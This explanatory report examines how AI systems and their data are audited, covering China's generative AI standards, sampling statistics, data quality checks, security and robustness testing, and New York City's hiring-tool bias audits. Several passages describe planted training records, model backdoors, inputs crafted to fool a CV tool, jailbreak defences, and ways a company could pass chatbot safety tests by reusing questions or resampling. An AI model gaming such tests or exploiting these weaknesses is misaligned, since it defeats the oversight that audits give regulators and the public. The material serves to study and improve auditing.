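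An item is acceptable if it contains none of the risks listed in the standard, which include incitement to subvert state power, harm to the national image, discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy. The pass rate therefore mostly measures how much of the content is permitted. A collection could pass even if it were full of harmless factual mistakes, or if nearly every engineer in it were a man, as long as no item insulted women.

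The pass marks come from an earlier technical document, TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). That document called for checking 4,000 items from the whole collection, while the final standard calls for 4,000 of each type of data, so a company with text, images and audio now has to check 12,000. The earlier document listed the pass marks among its requirements, but the final standard puts them in an appendix marked "for reference". The final standard also dropped a ban on training with information that the state has blocked, and a rule that data labellers must have enough time for each task. CSET, the Georgetown University centre that published the English translation, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and update their models so quickly.

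A companion standard, GB/T 45652, is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology—Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (2025). It covers the data for pre-training, which gives a model general knowledge, and for fine-tuning, which adapts it to particular fields. It has the same pass marks but still takes the 4,000 items from the whole collection. A company following both standards would need the larger sample.

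### What a sample of 4,000 can show

If an assessor checks 4,000 random items and 96% pass, the margin of error is small:

1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 / 4,000) ≈ 0.006

That is 0.6 percentage points, whether the collection has a million items or a billion. The sample is therefore good for detecting common problems. If 5% of the items were unacceptable, the collection would pass only about once in 500 attempts.

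Rare content is much harder to find. Suppose one item in 10,000 explains how to make a weapon. The chance that none of these items appears in the sample is:

(1 − 1/10,000)⁴⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.67

An assessor who checks 4,000 items has a 67% chance of finding none of these explanations, even though a collection of a billion items would contain 100,000 of them. The assessor would need to check about 30,000 items to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Finding one would not change the result, because the pass mark allows 160 unacceptable items out of 4,000. For content this dangerous, it makes more sense to search the whole collection.

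The software check covers far more items but can find only what the software recognises. If the software misses half of the unacceptable items and raises no false alarms, a collection with 4% unacceptable items will appear to have 2% and just pass. The assessor should first test the software on items that people have already judged.

An overall pass rate can also hide poor data in one part of the dataset. If 1% of the text is in Portuguese, the sample will contain about 40 Portuguese items. Even if half of them are unacceptable, the overall pass rate falls by only half a percentage point. Separate samples for each language would reveal the problem.

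Random sampling is worst at finding records that an attacker has planted, because a few hundred may be enough to cause harm and the attacker will try to make them look ordinary. GB/T 45652 recommends checking for planted records, but a company can skip this check and still pass.

### Where the data came from

To check where data came from, the auditor picks records at random, tries to trace each one to its source, and calculates the share with a valid trail. The trail should include the address for a web page and lead to a contract for a purchased dataset. Under GB/T 45652, the assessor checks at least 1,000 items from each type of source.

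An item of data fails if auditors can't trace its source, or if it came from a source the company shouldn't have used, such as a website whose owner had prohibited automated collection. China's suggested method allows no failures on this check, but it samples only 100 items. If 1% of the data were off limits, there would still be a 37% chance that the sample included none of it.

Even if the trail is complete, the company may not have been entitled to use the data. A seller may have given false assurances. People may also have supplied their data for another purpose, which is why Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to consider the original purpose of collecting personal data. The 50,000 people whose applications trained the CV tool were applying for jobs, and may never have agreed to help a vendor build a product. The auditor therefore has to read the contracts and consent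 forms as well as check that they exist.

### Completeness

The simplest measure of completeness is the share of records in which a field is blank. The auditor should calculate it for each group, because an overall figure can hide differences between them. Suppose years of experience is missing from 6% of the CV tool's records overall, but from 4% of men's records and 12% of women's. If both groups average ten years of experience and the software treats a blank as zero, the men will appear to average 9.6 years and the women 8.8. The model may then learn that women are less experienced. Blanks in the sex or race field make each group's selection rate uncertain.

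Whole records can also be missing, and the auditor needs an independent count to detect this. If an employer's website logged 60,000 applications but the training file contains 50,000, the auditor should ask what happened to the other 10,000. Losing them at random would do little harm. But if the employer routinely deleted applications from people who withdrew, and many withdrew because the interviews were hard to reach by wheelchair, the file would underrepresent disabled applicants.

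An auditor checking whether data is complete must decide which fields the tool needs and which people the data must cover. Article 10 doesn't require data to be complete in every respect, which would be impossible. A set of CVs used for hiring, for example, can leave out applicants' shoe sizes.

### Representativeness

The auditor compares each group's share of the data with its share of the people whom the system will affect. For a hiring tool, these are the likely applicants, who may differ greatly from the employer's current staff or the local population. Suppose the CV tool's records came from technology firms, where 6% of applicants were over 50, and a hospital now wants to use it for jobs where 30% are over 50:

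representation ratio = 0.06 / 0.30 = 0.2

Older applicants' share of the data is only a fifth of their share among the people the tool will assess. The AI Act sets no minimum for this ratio, and the number of older applicants matters too. Six per cent of 50,000 is 3,000 people, which may be plenty. But if the technology firms hired only 60 of them, the model has 60 examples of a successful older applicant. If the vendor set aside a tenth of the file for testing, the test data would include about six of those 60, far too few to measure how often the tool rejects good older applicants.

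Part 2 of ISO/IEC 5259 lists balance and representativeness as separate characteristics, and in the ordinary sense of the words they can conflict. A file with equal numbers of men and women is balanced, but it does not represent applicants for nursing jobs if 80% of them are women. A developer might reasonably train on a balanced file, because it has more examples from the smaller group, and test on a representative one, because it measures overall performance more accurately.

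Even a representative dataset contains any bias in managers' past decisions, so Article 10 also requires providers to examine the data for bias.

China's standards for generative AI address the diversity of data sources more than the diversity of people. Under GB/T 45652, each type of data must come from at least two sources, each supplying at least 1% of that type. A collection with 99% of its text from one source and 1% from another meets this rule. Read literally, the 1% minimum also prevents a company from using more than 100 sources for one type of data. A model trained on text from thousands of websites could comply only if the assessor counted many of them as a single source.

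### Label errors

A label is the answer that a model learns to predict, such as "suitable" or "unsuitable" for a CV. To check labels, an auditor can have experts label a random sample again without seeing the original labels. If they re-label 500 CVs and find 25 mistakes, the error rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. But if 5 of the mistakes were among 300 men and 20 were among 200 women, the rates are 1.7% for men and 10% for women. If most of those 20 women were suitable but had been labelled unsuitable, the model will learn to underrate women.

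The experts may also disagree with each other. Suppose two of them agree on 90% of the CVs, and each calls 90% unsuitable. They would agree on 82% by chance alone (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, adjusts for this:

kappa = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.44 indicates much weaker agreement than 90% suggests. When agreement is this low, the definition of "suitable" may be too vague to apply consistently, a problem that re-labelling won't solve.

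In generative AI, annotators write good answers for a model to imitate, or rank several answers to the same question. China's State Administration for Market Regulation issued a standard for this work, *Cybersecurity technology—Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (GB/T 45674, 2025). In one of its examples, a traveller asks about Beijing, and the answer marked as bad recommends going to Nanjing. Under the standard, annotators may not review items they annotated, and an arbitrator settles disagreements.

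Some annotations train a model to do tasks, and others train it to respond safely to risky requests. A reviewer must approve every safety annotation, and the company must discard a batch if more than 5% of its safety annotations fail. For ordinary tasks, someone must check a sample from each batch by hand, but the standard doesn't set a sample size or an acceptable error rate. A company that checked ten annotations in a batch of 10,000 would apparently comply. If 5% of the batch were wrong, the company would have a 60% chance of finding no errors.

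The final standard recommends that safety annotations make up at least 3% of all annotations. The draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024), had recommended that they make up 30% of the annotations for fine-tuning. Both figures measure the amount of safety material, so a company could reach either one with repetitive or poorly written examples.

### Duplicates

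Software can easily find exact copies of a record. To find near-copies, such as the same CV with a new date, the auditor uses software that scores how similar two records are, then checks a sample of the most similar pairs by hand.

Some duplication is harmless, but a person who applied for 20 jobs can influence the model 20 times as much as someone who applied once. CVs that appear in both the training and test data are a worse problem because they make the model look more accurate than it is. Suppose a model is right about 75% of new CVs and 100% of those it saw in training. If a fifth of the test CVs are copies of training CVs, its measured accuracy is 80% (0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 75%). The auditor should report the overlap between the two sets and repeat the test without the copies.

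The draft European standard on data has a section on the "semantic independence" of test data, according to Davenport. The phrase suggests a stricter test than searching for identical text, since two records can carry the same information in different words. To be safe, a developer should keep all of one person's applications together, in either the training data or the test data.

### Drift

Data that were accurate when a company collected them can poorly represent the people it deals with now. To detect this, auditors compare the old data with recent data, and a common measure of the change is the population stability index. For each category, the auditor subtracts the old share of the data from the new share, then multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new share to the old. The index is the sum of these products across all categories.

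| Applicants' experience | Share in training data | Share now |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5 years | 50% | 30% |
| 5 to 15 years | 30% | 30% |
| Over 15 years | 20% | 40% |

Here the index is about 0.24. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 means a small change and one above 0.25 a large one, so this tool needs a closer look. The index measures only how much the applicants have changed, so it would miss a change in what the job requires, such as an employer dropping its demand for a degree. To detect that, the auditor would have to test the model on recent examples of good and bad hires.

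A system can also distort its own future data. If the CV tool rejects people with career breaks, next year's training file will contain almost no successful examples of them. Article 10 requires particular attention to bias where a system's outputs influence later inputs. An auditor can look for this by comparing data from before and after the employer introduced the tool.

### When accurate data measure the wrong thing

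Data can pass all of these checks and still produce an unfair system. *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* (Ragnedda and Ruiu, 2026) describes a 2019 *Science* study of a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for additional care. The aim was to help the patients who needed it most, but the algorithm predicted each patient's future health care costs, because cost data were available and easy to measure. Cost was a proxy for need, that is, a measurable quantity used in its place.

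Cost was a misleading proxy for need because less money had been spent on Black patients than on white patients with comparable illnesses. Suppose two people have the same heart disease. One sees a specialist regularly and costs $10,000 a year, while the other struggles to get appointments and costs $6,000. Both bills are correct, and a model that predicts them perfectly will give the second person a lower score. The study found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. Using a closer measure of need would have raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

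An auditor who checked only the quality of the data could easily have approved this algorithm. The hospitals could have obtained every record lawfully, and the records could have had no blanks or duplicates. The patients in the data could have matched those the algorithm would later score. Comparing the labels with the bills would have revealed no errors, because the labels were actual costs.

Selection rates might not have exposed the problem either. Suppose 1,200 of 10,000 patients were Black, and the algorithm chose 1,000 people, of whom 177 were Black. It would have selected 15% of the Black patients and 9% of the others. The algorithm would therefore have appeared to favour Black patients in a New York-style bias audit, which compares selection rates without accounting for how ill the patients were.

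To find the problem, an auditor needs a second measure of need, such as the number of chronic illnesses or the results of blood tests. The auditor groups patients with similar scores and compares how ill the Black and white patients in each group are. If patients of one race are consistently sicker at the same score, the proxy understates their needs relative to the other's. The second measure may also be biased. People who rarely see a doctor have fewer diagnoses on record, so a count of illnesses could understate their needs too. Using several measures and checking whether they agree is safer.

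Article 10 requires providers to examine their assumptions about what the data measure, so auditors have a reason to look into this. Ragnedda and Ruiu want audits to go further by naming each proxy, explaining why it represents the real goal, and recording who chose the objective and what alternatives they considered. Otherwise, they argue, an audit can make a political choice look like a technical one, which they call "bias laundering". Writing this down would take little effort, but it might not have been enough in the health care case. A provider could have written a plausible explanation of why sicker patients cost more, and only a comparison with actual illness would have shown where that reasoning failed.

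The CV tool has a similar weakness because it uses managers' past decisions as a proxy for applicants' ability to do the job. The employer has no performance records for the people it rejected, so even flawless data can't show how many good applicants its managers turned away.

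## How do auditors test security, and what can a test show?

A tool trained on excellent data can still leak applicants' details, or give a high score to a CV that someone wrote to fool it. In laws on algorithms, "security" can mean protecting systems and data against intruders, making a model resist hostile inputs and tampered training data, or, in China, keeping harmful content out of a chatbot's answers. Each of these needs its own tests, and a system can pass one kind and fail the others.

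Part of the confusion comes from translation, because the Chinese word 安全 (ānquán) covers both "safety" and "security". GB/T 45654-2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation's standard for generative AI, uses "security" in its own English title. CSET's translators mostly chose "safety" because the standard deals mainly with accidents and unforeseen problems and less with deliberate sabotage. An English reader told that a chatbot passed a Chinese "security assessment" might assume that experts tried to break into it, although the assessors may have spent most of their time reading its answers.

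### What the EU requires

The European Commission's *Article 15*, the AI Act's text on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, covers the first two senses. High-risk systems must reach an "appropriate" level of all three and perform consistently throughout their lives. Robustness here means coping with errors and faults, for example by having a backup. Cybersecurity means resisting outsiders who try to change how the system behaves by exploiting its weaknesses. The article lists several AI-specific threats: tampering with training data or ready-made model components, inputs crafted to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model itself.

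The provider must take measures against these threats "where appropriate". The vendor of a hiring tool assesses itself, so it is the first to judge whether manipulated CVs are a serious enough threat to defend against. Article 15 sets no test or pass mark. It requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness, but doesn't mention cybersecurity in that sentence. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions and notes that researchers have paid them little attention.

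Some guidance turns the article into yes-or-no checks. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes a check on whether the provider has completed and recorded robustness tests under difficult conditions. A provider could truthfully answer yes even if its tool did badly in those tests.

### What California requires

California's cybersecurity audits concern the first sense and cover a company's whole security programme, whether or not it uses AI. According to Data Protection Report's *Getting Ready for California's New Cybersecurity Audit Requirements* (2026), a business covered by the state's privacy law needs a yearly audit if it earns at least half its revenue from selling or sharing personal information. It also needs one if its revenue exceeds $25 million and it handles either data on at least 250,000 consumers or households, or sensitive data on at least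 50,000 consumers.

The rules took effect on 1 January 2026, but the first audits will cover 2027. Businesses with revenue above $100 million must complete their reports by 1 April 2028, those with $50 million to $100 million by 1 April 2029, and smaller ones by 1 April 2030. Each must certify to the state's privacy agency that it has completed the audit, but the rules don't expressly require it to submit the report.

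The rules list 18 components of a security programme, including encryption, access controls, network monitoring, staff training and plans for recovering from an attack. One component covers vulnerability scans, penetration testing and "bug bounty and ethical hacking programs" (quoted in Illinois Lawyer Now's *Understanding California Cyber Audit Requirements*, 2026). These programs invite outsiders to report flaws, sometimes for a reward. None of the 18 specifically concerns hostile inputs to a model or tampered training data. A company could protect its applicants' records well, pass on every component, and still use a CV tool that is easy to fool.

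The auditor may be an employee, but the highest-ranking auditor must then report to an executive who isn't directly responsible for cybersecurity. Findings must not rely mainly on management's assertions, and Wilson Elser's *California's CCPA New Cybersecurity Audit Rules* lists documents, tests, samples and interviews as examples of acceptable evidence. The audit report must describe weaknesses and the company's plan and timetable for fixing them.

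Earlier drafts of the rules were stricter. According to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, the California Privacy Protection Agency dropped a requirement that internal auditors report to the board. Auditors also no longer have to explain why they left out a component they considered inapplicable, and they need to describe only the weaknesses they believe increase the risk to personal information. The agency wanted to make the rules easier to follow, but these changes give an internal auditor more room to leave out unfavorable information.

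The threat of a lawsuit may partly make up for this. Ropes & Gray's *California's CCPA Cybersecurity Audit Rule Takes Effect* (2026) predicts that audit reports will become key documents in investigations and litigation after cyberattacks. The law firm advises companies to run a mock audit under legal advice first. This should lead them to fix problems early, but it may also teach them to word the official report cautiously.

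### How China tests a chatbot's answers

GB/T 45654-2025 includes some requirements for security in all three senses. Companies must check their code for vulnerabilities, monitor inputs for attacks, and keep the computers that train a model separate from those that run it. They must also regularly inspect the model for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that an attacker has planted. But an assessor who follows the standard's appendix checks only that the company has a method for finding backdoors and records of using it.

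The assessment of answers is much more specific, covering 31 types of risk in five categories, with a minimum number of test questions for each type.

| Category | Types of risk | Examples | Minimum questions per type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Incitement to subvert state power, promotion of terrorism, obscenity | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, sex, age, occupation or health | 50 |
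| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | 20 |
| Failings in sensitive services, such as medical information | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers | 20 |

Companies must update the questions at least once a month. There are three tests:

| Questions | Minimum in the bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
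|---|---|---|---|
| Questions covering all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 checked by hand and 1,000 by software | At least 90% of answers free of the listed risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

The last test stops a company from passing by making its chatbot refuse every sensitive question. The test's questions cover topics such as China's political system, history and ethnic groups, as well as sex, age and health. The 90% mark is in the standard's main text, while the two refusal marks are in the appendix "for reference".

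As with training data, a good overall score can hide a failure in one area. If a bank of 2,000 questions includes the minimum of 50 on sex discrimination, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A chatbot could give a sexist answer to all 25 and still score 97.5%. The test also covers only what the chatbot writes, so it wouldn't reveal whether a model scores women's CVs lower.

A company can run the tests itself. The earlier TC260 document, archived in AGORA as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Technical Documentation)* (2024), let the provider do the assessment or hire a third-party agency, and required it to submit the report when filing. The 2025 standard is also meant for regulators and outside assessors. It suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retesting it, but doesn't require the company to keep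 those questions out of the final test. If some are reused, a good score may show only that the model has learned the answers.

A weak model can also pass by chance. Suppose a chatbot refuses 93% of the questions it should refuse. It would score at least 95% on about one in ten random samples of 300 such questions. If the company could draw a new sample after each failure and report only its best result, it would have a better than even chance of passing within seven attempts.

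### What a security auditor does

Suppose an auditor examines the CV tool vendor's security in the first two senses. The auditor and the vendor first agree on which systems the auditor may test, when, and whom to call if something breaks.

The auditor then compares the company's rules with its actual settings. If the rules require access to end the day someone leaves the company, the auditor can check a list of leavers against the list of working accounts. Logs record who used the system and when. The auditor can also use them to check whether anyone responded to warnings, which offer little protection if staff ignore them.

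In a penetration test, specialists try to break in with the company's permission. They may find that several small weaknesses, each acceptable alone, together give access to applicants' records. A checklist would probably miss this. But unlike a criminal, the specialists might have only two weeks and a list of systems they may not touch.

Adversarial testing applies the same idea to the model. Testers give it inputs meant to mislead it and count how often its decision changes when it shouldn't. To look for tampered training data, they compare the files with records of where the data came from and check the trained model for unexplained behaviour. The auditor then ranks the findings by seriousness and tests again after the company fixes them, because a repair can fail or create a new problem.

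### What 1,000 clean tests show

Suppose the testers try 1,000 inputs and the model handles all of them correctly. Its failure rate could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the rate p at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

If a model passes 1,000 tests without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that its failure rate is at most about 0.3%, which would allow up to about 3,000 failures in a million uses. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of tests, so showing that a model fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million tests without a failure.

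This calculation assumes that the tests are independent and resemble real use. A thousand slight variations on 20 questions provide little more evidence than the 20 questions would. Asking a chatbot each question once isn't enough either. If it gives a dangerous answer to some question 1% of the time, a single test will probably miss it, but someone who asks 300 times has a 95% chance of getting that answer at least once. The method in China's standard doesn't mention asking a question more than once.

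Even a perfectly designed random test offers little protection against an attacker, because attackers don't choose inputs at random. Suppose one input in 100,000 fools the CV tool. A test of 1,000 random inputs has a 99% chance of missing all such inputs. An attacker with software that tries 300,000 inputs has a 95% chance of finding at least one, and would need far fewer attempts if each response hinted at what to try next. The attacker can then reuse that input and share it with others, so the tool could fail in most of its next 1,000 uses even though its measured failure rate was practically zero.

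Auditors can respond by searching for weak points themselves. This is a better test of security, but the 0.3% limit no longer applies because the inputs aren't a random sample. A clean result then means that these particular testers found nothing with the time and access they had. The audit report should describe the testers' skills, time and access so that readers can judge the result.

### Certified robustness

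For some models, mathematics can rule out a whole range of attacks without testing each one. A robustness certificate guarantees that a model's decision about a particular input will stay the same if someone changes that input by no more than a set distance, called the radius. For images, the distance is usually the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, with each value on a scale from 0 to 1.

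One way to get such a guarantee is to build a model whose output can't change quickly. If the output changes by at most K for each unit of distance, and the model decides between two answers by whether its output is above or below zero, then:

certified radius = |output| / K

With an output of 0.6 and a K of 2, no change smaller than 0.3 can reverse the decision. Calculating this takes a single run of the model, but the restriction makes it harder to build an accurate model. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) applied the method to models with up to two billion weights and tested them on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Their best model for a radius of 0.14 classified 57.0% of the images correctly, and 41.2% correctly with a certificate. For a radius of 1, those figures fell to 41.0% and 22.4%.

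These distances are tiny. Within a radius of 0.14, someone could change one colour value in one pixel by 36 of its 255 steps, or make a much fainter change across the whole picture. A shadow across a road sign would change the image far more.

The other main method, randomized smoothing, works with almost any model. The company adds random noise to many copies of an input, runs the model on each, and takes the most common answer. If nearly all the copies get the same answer, a small change can't overturn the majority:

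certified radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Here σ is the amount of noise, p is a cautious estimate of the share of copies that get the winning answer, and Φ⁻¹ converts that share into a number of standard deviations. If σ is 0.5 and p is 90%, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

In *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026) used this method with 2,000 runs per image and got a correct, certified answer for 56% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14. Every input in actual use would also need 2,000 runs, because the guarantee applies to the majority vote across runs and not to a single run of the model. If one run cost a tenth of a cent, each decision would cost $2.

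Researchers are reducing the computation required. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports certification nearly ten times faster than ordinary smoothing. Zargarbashi and colleagues cut the total to 51 runs, but with a weaker guarantee. On average, an attacker can change the decision on at most 5% of inputs without the check noticing. This limit isn't guaranteed for any particular input or group of people, so the missed attacks could all affect the same group.

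Certificates are much less useful for text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) explains that the usual noise has no clear equivalent in text, because a word can't be changed slightly the way a pixel's brightness can. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) add in *CluCERT* that existing methods for language models give loose guarantees and need a lot of computation. The certificates in *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (Liu, Chong and colleagues, 2026) cover small edits to the characters in a message, but many real attacks change its meaning. The guarantee also weakens as a conversation continues. If each turn is safe with a probability of at least 95%, multiplying the probabilities guarantees only about a 60% chance that all of the first ten turns are safe (0.95¹⁰).

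Defences against tampered training data have also made some progress. Earlier ones mostly lacked proofs, but *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) presents what it describes as the first certified guarantees for models that generate text.

A certificate doesn't show that a decision is right. If a CV tool wrongly rejects a woman, a certificate guarantees that it would still reject her after a small change to her CV.

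### Do security audits reduce risk?

Sceptics can argue that a security audit finds flaws but never shows that none remain, and the history of AI defences supports them. Zargarbashi and colleagues note that stronger attacks have defeated many defences that lacked proofs, and Hu and colleagues warn that models that pass current tests may fail against future attacks.

This argument is stronger for models than for ordinary controls. An auditor can check every account on a system and be sure that, on that day, each requires a second login step. But no auditor can test a model on every possible CV. Certificates come closest to providing certainty about a model, but only for very small changes.

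Repeated testing can also show more than a single audit. If a company asks an unchanged chatbot 1,000 new questions every month for a year and finds no failures, the upper limit on its failure rate falls from 0.3% after the first month to 0.025% at the end of the year. If the model changes during the year, the company can't simply add up the results, but it may catch a fault that an update introduced. China's standard sensibly requires a new assessment after every important update.

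It is harder to show that audits reduce successful attacks. California's agency expects companies to devote more resources to security if a senior executive has to receive the report. That seems plausible, but the first audit period doesn't begin until January 2027. Research from 2025 and 2026 shows more clearly that tools have improved than that companies have become safer. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at a radius of 0.14 rose from 35.0% for a 2023 model to 41.2% for LipNeXt. Verification tools are also becoming easier to compare. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which eight teams ran their tools on the same problems, using hardware of equal cost.

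Regular security audits are worthwhile on balance, because attackers can no longer use a flaw once the company has repaired it. For a buyer, a vendor that can show several years of discovered flaws, prompt repairs and successful retests may well be a safer choice than one whose auditors have never found anything.

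## What happened when New York City required bias audits?

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software, so it has the longest record of what such a rule achieves. Researchers found few published audits, and those had serious gaps. State officials found that the city rarely checked whether employers were complying. No one yet knows whether the law has made hiring fairer.

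### What Local Law 144 requires

The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) covers software that gives a score, classification or recommendation and that employers use to "substantially assist or replace" human judgement in hiring or promotion. Under the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), a tool meets that standard only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached another way, such as a recruiter's opinion. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

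These conditions cover how an employer uses the software as well as the software itself. An employer that gives a CV score 40% of the weight in its decisions, and a written test and an interview 30% each, needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, it no longer needs one, even though it uses the same software on the same applicants.

The law applies only to jobs based at an office in the city at least part of the time and to remote jobs attached to an office there. It doesn't cover software that searches a bank of CVs for people to invite to apply, because those people haven't yet applied for a specific job.

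An employer that uses a covered tool must have it audited every year by an auditor who neither works for nor has a financial stake in the employer or the vendor. The employer must post the summary of rates and impact ratios, or a link to it, in the jobs section of its website and keep it there for six months after last using the tool. It must also give the date it began using the tool.

The auditor should normally use "historical data", meaning records of the tool's use on real applicants. If there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor may use "test data", which is any other data. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has set no standard for statistical significance or for test data, saying it wanted to leave room for best practices to develop. It also prohibits auditors from inferring applicants' sex or race, so they can't use surnames and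 addresses to fill gaps in the records. An employer that never asks applicants their sex or race could therefore have an audit based entirely on test data.

Employers must notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but employers don't have to provide one.

The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation, and so is a failure to give a required notice.

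The law sets no pass mark, so an employer can comply by publishing even very unequal results. In one of the city's own sample audits, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and ten of the 14 combined race and sex groups have impact ratios below 0.8, including Asian women at 0.33.

### How many employers published an audit?

Soon after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black reported in *NYC AI Audit Law* that a search had found only five companies' audit results, even with tips from lawyers and auditors.

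A much larger search followed about five months after the law took effect. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and look through the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (5%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3%).

These figures don't establish widespread noncompliance. An employer without a posted audit may not use such software, or may use it in a way that the definition doesn't cover. It may never have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may have an audit and be withholding it on legal advice, or have posted it where the students didn't look. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law because they don't know whether the law applies. The 18 audits would mean a compliance rate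 of 90% if only 20 of the 391 employers used a covered tool, but 9% if 200 did.

Employers also have a reason not to publish their audit results, because a low impact ratio could be used as evidence against them in a discrimination case. Such a case can cost far more than the fines, which Wright and colleagues put at a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year. The federal government's retreat in 2026 from cases based on unequal outcomes may have eased employers' fear a little, but applicants can still sue.

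### What did the published audits contain?

Gerchick and colleagues did the fullest study, collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city keeps no central collection, so the search took six people hundreds of hours. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the team had properly saved it. They found 44 reports posted by 31 organisations, containing 116 audits, each of one tool for one type of position. Only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, had audits the team could find. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications, though much of that software may fall outside the law.

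Of the 116 audits, 53% included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier search, in which 96% of 386 ratios were above 0.8, because each audit can contain many ratios. A full audit can have 23: two for sex, seven for race and 14 for the combined groups. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 61% of full audits would include at least one that did.

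The low ratios all came from comparisons by race or by race and sex together, not by sex alone. Gerchick and colleagues also looked separately at each set of comparisons within an audit. In 41% of the sets with a ratio below 0.8, a non-white group was selected or scored highly at less than four-fifths of the white rate. The other 59% showed no clear pattern in which groups did well or badly. Some of this is probably chance, since the groups defined by both race and sex are often tiny.

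Published audits may also be more favourable than unpublished ones. Suppose 60 of 100 tools have good results and 40 have bad ones, and that employers publish half of the good results but only a tenth of the bad. Readers would see 30 good audits and four bad ones, and might conclude that 88% of tools were fine. Wright and colleagues suggest that they may have seen so few low ratios because employers can decide for themselves whether the law covers them. But employers do publish some unfavourable results, since the later study found low ratios in more than half of the audits.

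Many audits were too incomplete to support a firm conclusion either way. The table shows what Gerchick and colleagues found missing or unclear.

| Missing or unclear | How often | Do the city's rules require it? |
|---|---|---|
| Date the employer began using the tool | 86% of audits | Yes |
| Sex or race of some applicants | 83% of audits | No, only the number of such applicants |
| Job or type of position | 62% of audits | No |
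| Whether the data were historical or test data | 9% of reports | Yes, as part of explaining the data |
| Name of the auditor | 3.4% of audits | No |

In several audits, applicants whose sex or race was unknown far outnumbered those for whom it was known, so the true ratios could be very different from the published ones. The researchers could estimate how different only because the city, after public comments on its draft, had added a requirement to disclose the number of unknowns.

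About 16% of the reports used test data, and some of those data were nearly worthless. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. With random scores, about half of each large group will score above the median, so each of those groups will have a ratio close to 1 regardless of how the real tool behaves. The statute requires testing the tool, and it is hard to see how this qualifies. In another case, the test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate.

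Three-quarters of the reports used historical data, but readers often couldn't tell which employers it came from, because auditors are allowed to pool records from several. Gerchick and colleagues noticed that audits posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington, all for tools from the vendor HireVue, appeared to share results from the same underlying analyses. This may have been lawful, but someone applying to JetBlue would learn little from its report about how the company's use of the tool affected its applicants.

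Auditors didn't agree on the basic calculation. Under the city's definition, an impact ratio can't be higher than 1, but 54% of the audits included a ratio above 1, generally because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

The audits also don't reveal a trend. The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some successors seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier report, and without version numbers nobody could tell whether a change in the ratios reflected a change in the tool.

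Some companies nonetheless made strong claims about their audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" even when data on sex or race was missing for the vast majority of applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which it had failed a tool. The city's rules don't define a pass mark, so auditors can make up their own.

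Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues said they had difficulty getting the data they needed, according to a summary by Gerchick and colleagues. They also worried that the law left so much open to interpretation that a dishonest company could pick the most favourable data, or follow the wording while defeating the purpose. Interviews can't show how often this happens, but the random test data suggest that the worry was reasonable.

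### What the state found when it audited the city

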